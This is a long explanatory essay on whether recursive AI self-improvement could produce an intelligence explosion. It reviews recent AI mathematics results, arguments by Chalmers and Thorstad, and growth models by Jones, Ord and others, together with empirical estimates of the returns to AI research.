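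A test with known answers can show only that AI has caught up with the people who wrote the test. Solving open problems is better evidence that AI has gone further. In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. That autumn an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. Rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

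In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that tightly limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Anthropic had given Claude the problem earlier in the year, and the company's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts that Claude failed but made progress on a related question. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the successful proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Independent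 experts confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis, but nobody can yet explain the proof in ordinary mathematical terms.

Alpöge spent months on the Riemann proof, so it shows what a person and an AI can do together but is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. By contrast, most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October needed only a single prompt. But AI still can't solve many problems at ordinary cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 of the more interesting and difficult open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any, scoring 3 per cent, or about two problems.

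AI passed the level of most mathematicians at proving theorems without any sign of a barrier there, and it has solved some problems on which every human attempt had failed. This supports the extension premise for one important ability. It is less clear whether the premise holds for the rest of mathematics, let alone the rest of intellectual work.

### Proving theorems is not all of mathematics

In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that proof is only the latest part of mathematics to face automation. Eminent mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over in the twentieth century. Software then took over most routine manipulation of formulas. Ord places asking good questions and opening new fields above proof.

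Asking good questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. The mathematical statements that would fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could settle each in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by checking them all. Ord also gives a rough measure of how much a question contributes to a theorem: the answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss, and the question supplies the rest.

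New fields let people ask questions that nobody could previously have expressed. Ord's examples include probability theory and the geometry of curved and higher-dimensional spaces. He thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of this geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, by drawing in the sand, yet it took about two thousand years for anyone to think of them. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can create new fields, partly because there is no good test of this ability and so no obvious way to train for it.

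The famous proofs of the following months don't supply the evidence that Ord says is missing. Riemann posed his question in 1859, and the Navier–Stokes problem was on a list of prize questions, so in both cases people had already done the part that Ord considers hardest. But a lack of evidence so far gives no reason to expect a permanent limit at the human level, and Ord allows that AI may take over this work too, perhaps very quickly.

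Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields. He thinks this weakness will matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want theories that help people understand, but AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and they can test whether a method does. If Patel is right, AI could become very good at designing AI while still being a rather unimaginative mathematician. Chalmers's next step depends on this ability to design AI.

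### Does each improvement make the next one possible?

The amplification premise adds repetition to Good's argument. Suppose people build the first AI+ and it is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. Chalmers argues that this machine could then build one more intelligent than itself by at least the same proportion, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches it by the 49th generation, because 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107.

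The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is always a correspondingly better designer of intelligent systems. A designer 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor must be able to produce a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the predecessor could have. If the gains start at 10 per cent but keep halving, as in the earlier examples, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than people, which would make them AI+ but leave them far short of AI++.

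Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of AI, and only for the 49 generations. He accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious threat, but thinks a 10 per cent gain is more likely to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference between them fairly small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

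### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers and Bostrom largely assume the growth they are trying to establish. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that its intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

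Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example, Turing, is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high for dozens of generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's own machines could design anything. Both objections seem right. Chalmers can avoid the second by restating the thesis purely in terms of design ability, but then the Turing example no longer supports it.

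Bostrom takes the rate at which AI improves to be the design effort that goes into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If recalcitrance falls as AI becomes more intelligent, growth becomes explosive. To show that this could happen, Bostrom supposes that AI's abilities double every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, and suggests that this fits the history of computing. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He cites an economic study which found that the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that only huge increases in labour and capital kept chips improving on schedule, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

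Thorstad also gives five reasons to doubt that such growth will happen. Of these, the recent record most weakens his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad rightly finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also supports the claim with a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

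However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as Walsh's point about logarithms implies. In chess's Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. People care about what a machine can do, and steady gains on a technical measure can take it from failing most of the problems in a test to solving nearly all of them, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4. Thorstad has a stronger argument if the point is about cost. If every further step takes many times more computing power than the last, progress will eventually become unaffordable.

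Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Recent progress weakens this argument a little. In 2024 it would have seemed extraordinary to predict that AI would solve two Millennium Prize problems within two years, so people's sense of what is implausible has not been a reliable guide. But two years of rapid progress are not evidence that growth will continue through many generations. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

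The other three reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical resources are limited. Success in mathematics doesn't refute any of them. It shows that AI can make discoveries, but not how quickly discoveries in AI research become harder, or how much of that research has to wait for experiments. Nor does it directly test the proportionality thesis, since skill at proofs is different from skill at designing AI. For example, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, which is closer to the work of building AI.

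Thorstad's criticism therefore leaves the amplification premise without the support that Chalmers and Bostrom tried to give it, although it doesn't show that the premise is false. The criticism hardly weakens the extension premise, because a machine could go well beyond the human level through a few more rounds of improvement, each harder than the last, without an intelligence explosion.

### Two kinds of ceiling

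How far machines could go beyond the human level depends partly on whether intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter's simple example is noughts and crosses. Most people can learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could not play better than that. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game would take an impractical amount of computation, so a chess program can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

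Hutter suspects that intelligence in general may be more like chess. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measures it on a scale from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. On this definition, intelligence can't grow without limit, and how far machines could surpass people depends on where people are on the scale. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top, and doubts that they are, but says he cannot rule it out.

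A limit on intelligence is different from a limit on what intelligence can achieve. In noughts and crosses, for example, even the best possible player can't force a win against someone who makes no mistakes. No amount of intelligence would help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin, and a brilliant doctor can't cure a patient whose disease has already destroyed the brain. If many of the things people want are like this, machines could be vastly more intelligent than we are and not achieve much more.

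Machines might also reach a limit on individual intelligence fairly soon and still become far more capable, by building better tools and working together in larger numbers. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. People today are not obviously much more intelligent than their ancestors of five thousand years ago, but better tools and accumulated knowledge let them do things those ancestors could not.

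Even a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects in a competition. Hutter compares this, admitting the analogy is weak, to a sporting event in which the winner finishes a fraction of a second ahead and takes everything. AI systems that were only slightly better than the best people at trading or military planning might still win most of the time.

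## How can self-improvement produce explosive growth?

Chalmers's series takes 49 generations to reach superintelligence. That would be just under a year if each generation takes a week, or nearly five centuries if each takes ten years. Researchers estimate the timing of such a process by writing an equation for how fast AI improves, given how good it already is.

Most recent models use algorithmic efficiency, A, in place of intelligence, which is hard to measure. A rises as AI needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.

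### Three kinds of growth

The simplest equation is:

growth of A per year = k × A^p

The constant k sets the speed at the start. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly the current size of A affects its further growth, and there are three cases:

- p below 1: doubling A less than doubles its yearly growth. A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is 0, for example, A rises by the same amount every year.
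- p equal to 1: doubling A exactly doubles its yearly growth, so the percentage stays the same. This is exponential growth.
- p above 1: doubling A more than doubles its yearly growth. The percentage keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular. For example, suppose p = 2 and A starts at 1, growing at first at a rate of 1 per year. A reaches 2 after six months, 4 after another three months and 8 after another month and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the doubling times add up to exactly one year, and A grows without limit as the year ends. Good's halving gains follow the same arithmetic, but there progress stalls because the gains themselves shrink and never add up to more than twice the first.

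In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) said he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to make A infinite in a finite time. Any exponent p above 1 is enough, but it takes longer as p gets closer to 1. If g is the initial growth rate, A becomes infinite after 1/((p − 1) × g) years.

### Deriving the exponent from a theory of research

The value of p depends on how research works. The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

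growth of A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. The other two letters stand for different kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ. If λ is 0.7, that is a factor of 1.6.
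- β (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of A divides its percentage growth by 2^β, unless the research workforce grows. If β is 0.5, that is a factor of 1.4.

With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β. This is always below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms. Technology has nonetheless advanced at a fairly steady rate, which Jones attributes to growth in the population and, with it, the number of researchers.

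Once AI does all the research, L depends on A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that recent models take. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available for research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

growth of A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, p = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which speeds research by a factor of 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a version of this rule that also accounts for a shortage of chips for experiments, which makes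 extra AI labour less useful.

Economists often express the same condition in terms of r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and economists can estimate it from the record of human research. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two numbers differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, p is 1.2 and r is 1.4. Notation varies between papers. Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, and Davidson and Houlden use p for something else.

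The exponent can also be seen as the combined strength of two feedback loops, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the first, existing methods affect the search for new ones. In the second, better AI affects that search. In Jones's equation, the first loop has strength 1 − β, and the second has strength λ once AI does the research. Progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1. The strength of a loop with several links is the product of the links' strengths, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak.

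There may be other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, computing power is fixed, and A is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year (g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10). That is a little faster than one measure of recent progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

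Let β be 0.5 throughout, and vary only λ. The table shows how many times larger A has become:

| Years since automation | λ = 0.7 (p = 1.2, r = 1.4) | λ = 0.5 (p = 1, r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (p = 0.9, r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 217 | 27 | 17 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 81 | 38 |
| 4.5 | 5.6 billion | 140 | 56 |

With λ = 0.7, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the last. A becomes infinite after 1/(0.2 × 1.10), or about 4.5 years. The pace of progress reaches ten times its initial level after about 4.1 years, when A has risen 100,000-fold. The pace rises tenfold again within the next five months, and tenfold again about two weeks later.

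With λ = 0.4, each doubling of A takes 7 per cent longer than the last, and the pace halves after about nine years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this case as "fizzling out", but progress starts fast enough that A has risen about a thousandfold by then.

Similarly, an exponent above 1 does not guarantee dramatic acceleration. If p were 1.01, the pace would take 82 years to rise tenfold, and A would have to grow by a factor of 10^100 first. No real system could improve that much, so the growth would look exponential for as long as it lasted. In practice, how far p is above 1 matters much more than whether it is above 1.

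The start of an explosion can also look ordinary. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, this produces Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in a finite time, which is the singularity. If human research alone would double the speed of computers every two years, then fourteen years before the singularity computers would be less than 1 per cent faster than they would be without the feedback. Even three years before it, they would be only 55 per cent faster.

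Moravec thought the assumption about knowledge was too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He weakened it in several ways and found the singularity surprisingly hard to eliminate. Growth became merely exponential when speed increased in direct proportion to knowledge, but the singularity returned when speed increased with the square of knowledge.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

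In all the equations so far of the form A^p, faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord's first correction is that this comes from that form and isn't true of all such growth.

Let the growth of A per year be any function of A, written f(A). The time A needs to make a small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), just as the time a car needs to cover a short distance is the distance divided by its speed. Adding up the times for all the small gains from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

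time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

If this total is finite, the growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The condition also requires f(A) to stay positive as A increases, since otherwise A would stop rising.

If f(A) = A × log(A), which grows slightly faster than A itself, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. But the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These numbers have no finite total, like the shrinking gains of the machine in the earlier example, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. At one possible speed, A would square every year, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, so the number of zeros would grow exponentially.

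Ord gives an example of how such growth could arise. Suppose there are A AI researchers, who learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of their number. Total progress is then proportional to A × log(A). Moravec found the same kind of growth in 2003, and also found that merely squaring the logarithm restores the singularity. Ord accepts that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this kind, and that a bit of crowding or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily push the process out of it.

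### Improvement comes in rounds

Ord's second correction matters more. The equations above assume that every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, someone, or some AI, has to build and test an improved system before it can contribute. Progress therefore rises in steps, like the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. Ord calculates that each step would last about a tenth of a second if the two were 30 metres apart, but in AI research a step can take months.

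For example, suppose that A starts at 1 and each round of improvement adds A². The next values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each round takes a year, A grows very quickly but is still finite at every date. In the smooth version of the same rule, which is the earlier example with p = 2, A becomes infinite after one year, when the version with rounds has just reached 2.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, there can be no singularity, however large the gains from each round. By any given date, the process has completed a finite number of rounds, each of which added a finite amount. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before some date, which is possible only if the generation time, the time one round takes, shrinks toward zero.

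Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speeds double every two years and AI takes over the research that keeps them doubling. After the first doubling, the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In terms of Jones's equation, the model assumes that there is no crowding and that ideas never get harder to find (λ = 1 and β = 0).

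The original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), was smooth and combined human and artificial researchers. In the model, computing costs halved every four years at first, and every two years once the AI research community was as large as the human one. Solomonoff calculated that the "infinity point" would come about 11 years after the price of ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain had fallen to $100 million, if someone spent $10 million a year on them. Spending a tenth as much would delay it only to about 21.5 years. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, since in science it usually means that the equations are breaking down, but he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

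Ord turns the point about rounds into a theorem. When AI improves in rounds, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the second fails, A never rises above its starting level plus the total of the gains. If both hold, all of the infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and A passes any given level after finitely many of them. So A passes every level before that date.

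The two conditions are independent, and spectacular success on one can't make up for failure on the other. Ord compares two processes:

- In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The times have no finite total, so there is no singularity.
- In the second, the times shrink very slightly faster (the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years), and the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 … to A. The times have a finite total and the gains do not, so there is a singularity.

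The second process is not more alarming than the first just because it has a singularity. A singularity describes what happens in the limit, and a process without one can be far faster at every stage that anyone would live to see. If A starts at 1 in both, the first process reaches a number with 620 digits after about two years. The second takes about a hundred years to get a little past 500, and nearly all of its climb to infinity comes in the last few months.

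Ord concludes that a process that improves in rounds will by default grow faster than exponentially but without a singularity. This corrects the mathematics of the worked example, but progress still accelerates. If each round has a fixed length and p is still 1.2, A grows by a larger percentage each round.

This is also why Ord thinks researchers should not confuse generation time with doubling time. If every round takes three months but successive rounds multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls toward zero while the generation time stays at three months.

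### The likely phases of an explosion

It seems very unlikely that generation times could shrink all the way to zero, since some steps in making better AI will always take a certain amount of time. Ord thinks a floor of this kind could well end the acceleration before AI approaches any ceiling on its abilities. If each round then improves AI by about the same percentage, an explosion has four phases:

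1. Human researchers do all the work and A grows exponentially, at the speed that people can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. A grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The worked example shows how a floor on the length of each round could limit the acceleration. Suppose each round doubles A and the rounds shorten by 13 per cent each time as before, but no round can take less than three months. The rounds reach this floor after almost three years, when A has risen 128-fold. From then on, A doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold rise each year. Measured in doublings, that is two and a half times the original pace. Without a floor, the pace would keep rising, to ten times the original and beyond.

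The ceiling can also slow progress long before AI reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of A and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.4 and the ceiling is a millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings, r drops below 1 after six doublings and the pace never reaches twice its initial level. Without the ceiling, the pace would have risen about sixteenfold by the time A had improved a millionfold. Davidson and Houlden warn that their way of lowering r is very specific and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. But some early decline is plausible, and an equation with a constant p leaves it out.

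The ceiling may also be lower than the highest physically possible intelligence. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other method could achieve with the same computing power. Progress could also stall for lack of training data, or because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. If so, different explosions could end at very different levels of intelligence.

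According to the summary of a July 2026 interview by Wiblin (2026), Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think that makes it safe. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. By the definition used here, that would be an intelligence explosion, even without a singularity or faster-than-exponential growth.

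### What is A measuring?

Even if A did become infinite, AI might not become infinitely intelligent. In the models derived from Jones's equation, A is efficiency, and more of it means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord says these models describe a labour explosion. He sees this as a rough lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

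But greater efficiency may not improve every ability. Ord doubts that today's methods would make AI good at everything, even with unlimited computing power, because much recent progress depends on training with problems whose answers a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop could improve the narrow abilities much more than the broad ones.

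Whether progress is faster than exponential also depends on the scale. If A is squared every year, it grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm doubles every year, which is exponential growth. Whether growth is singular doesn't depend on this choice, because if A rises without limit in a finite time, so does its logarithm. In practice, though, singular growth is the less likely of the two.

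The robustness disappears when one measure can go to infinity while another can't. Ord's example is the reliability of a machine. A machine that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right fails once in every 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails once in every 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the average time between failures goes to infinity, but the machine has only stopped making mistakes at those tasks.

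Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, one of the most popular measures of AI progress, has this problem. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before AI becomes unreliable at it. The horizon has been growing exponentially or perhaps faster. But an infinite horizon would only mean that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the task. The AI might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

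We also can't tell from a few years of data whether growth is heading for a singularity. A measure that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Both of Ord's conditions concern everything that happens later, and the returns can change along the way. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, acceleration that sustains itself now may not do so forever.

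Small measurement errors also matter. After the first year of the worked example, A has grown 3.5-fold in the case that explodes and 2.8-fold in the case that slows down, and real measures of AI progress are probably too rough to tell the two apart with confidence. Ord would still count an estimate of p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of training currently take, since this is easier to observe.

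## Will diminishing returns stop the acceleration?

Whether the worked example ended in an explosion or a slowdown depended on two assumed values, λ for crowding and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. A common objection to the intelligence explosion is that β is too large. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each advance takes more work than the last, and AI researchers would face this problem too.

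A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, makes this objection by comparing machine design with chess, where returns diminish. If the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would improve itself only twice as fast as one with 1,000, and intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. The post's author, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds this very plausible but admits that nobody can be sure machine design is like chess. Records of actual research are better evidence than this analogy.

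### Ideas do get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the rate of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it. Thorstad cites this study for the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. Research productivity has also fallen in farming and medicine. Chan and colleagues, who think an intelligence explosion is possible, accept that these fields have needed much more research labour just to keep progressing at the same rate.

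This confirms that β is above 0 in those fields, as the models derived from Jones's equation assume. But progress wouldn't necessarily slow down once AI did the research, because that depends on r, the returns to research effort, which can be well above 1 even where ideas are getting much harder to find.

The number of transistors on the best chips, for example, doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period, so research effort had to grow about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, to keep up the pace. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, which makes r about 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated steeply despite diminishing returns.

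Other fields could be much less favourable. Suppose a crop's yield doubles while research effort on it doubles three times. Then r is only a third, and progress would slow down even if each doubling of yield also doubled the number of plant breeders.

Higher crop yields don't produce plant breeders. Better chips run better design tools, but chip companies still had to hire their engineers. But once AI does all AI research, the research workforce grows whenever the software gets more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in about four years without any new chips. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The record of other fields is good reason to think AI researchers will find progress getting harder, but we can't tell from it whether their numbers will grow fast enough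 to make up for that.

### How large is r for AI?

Researchers estimate r for AI by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as in the chip example. This works when efficiency has been growing by a steady percentage, because the added effort must then have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty.

Neither rate is easy to measure. Since 2024, AI companies have published little about how much computation they use to train models, so recent gains in efficiency are uncertain. Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, computing power for running AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. If an input takes a third of the budget, for example, 10 per cent more of it should raise total effort by about 3 per cent. This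 method assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly.

The spending shares are mostly unknown, but in this case they may not matter much. Total staff at the leading companies have been doubling or tripling each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. The larger problem is efficiency, for which they list several conflicting estimates. Each implies a different r:

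| Estimated yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | r, if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, for the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process | 2.1 |

With fixed computing power and full automation, progress would fizzle out at the first value and accelerate sharply at the last. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the border between these outcomes.

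Other researchers have reached somewhat higher figures. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from historical data on AI progress. Its central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty, according to Chan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) as evidence that better algorithms would not keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers stayed fixed, and that AI would also have to add research labour. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, leaving aside any human attempt to slow it down.

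Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held progress back, the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That is much faster than in the worked example, where r was 1.4 and the pace took 4.1 years to rise tenfold. The timing also depends on crowding and on how fast efficiency is growing at the start. In the notation used earlier, the pace rises tenfold after 0.9/((p − 1) × g) years. With r at 1.4 in every case, this gives:

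| Growth of efficiency when AI takes over | No crowding (λ = 1) | Some crowding (λ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

A forecast of 1.5 years is therefore reasonable if efficiency is already growing very fast, but too short if the lower estimates of that growth are right.

Holding r constant is also a big assumption. In these four cases, efficiency has to rise between about 3,000-fold and 100,000-fold before the pace is ten times as fast. For comparison, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. Assuming a constant r therefore means extrapolating well beyond anything researchers have observed. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a gradual fall in r was enough to keep the pace from even doubling. The historical estimates may also credit researchers with some progress that was due to computing power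 for experiments, which grew throughout the period.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

People still do part of AI research, so even a high r would not guarantee acceleration today. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop as it currently is. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many AI benchmarks, and divide the loop into three links:

1. More research effort makes AI more efficient. The strength of this link is r, which they set at 1.
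2. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable. They estimate that the ECI score rises by about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles, which is a strength of 6.5 in the units of the model.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort. Nobody has measured the strength of this link directly.

Acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, if the three strengths multiplied together exceed 1. The first two are 1 and 6.5, so the third must be at least about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

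The threshold exists because another ECI point requires about 15 per cent more efficiency, which takes about 15 per cent more research effort when r is 1. If the last point increased research effort by more than that, the next one will arrive sooner.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but in a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4). A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

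This is a rough calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, but they use a different model's score. More importantly, research also depends on computing power, so a fourfold gain in the work that engineers do by hand produces less than a fourfold gain in research. This all suggests that the average was below 9 per cent.

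However, the latest of the 16 points may well have been worth more than the average one, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation as evidence that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, which also suggests that AI is approaching the threshold.

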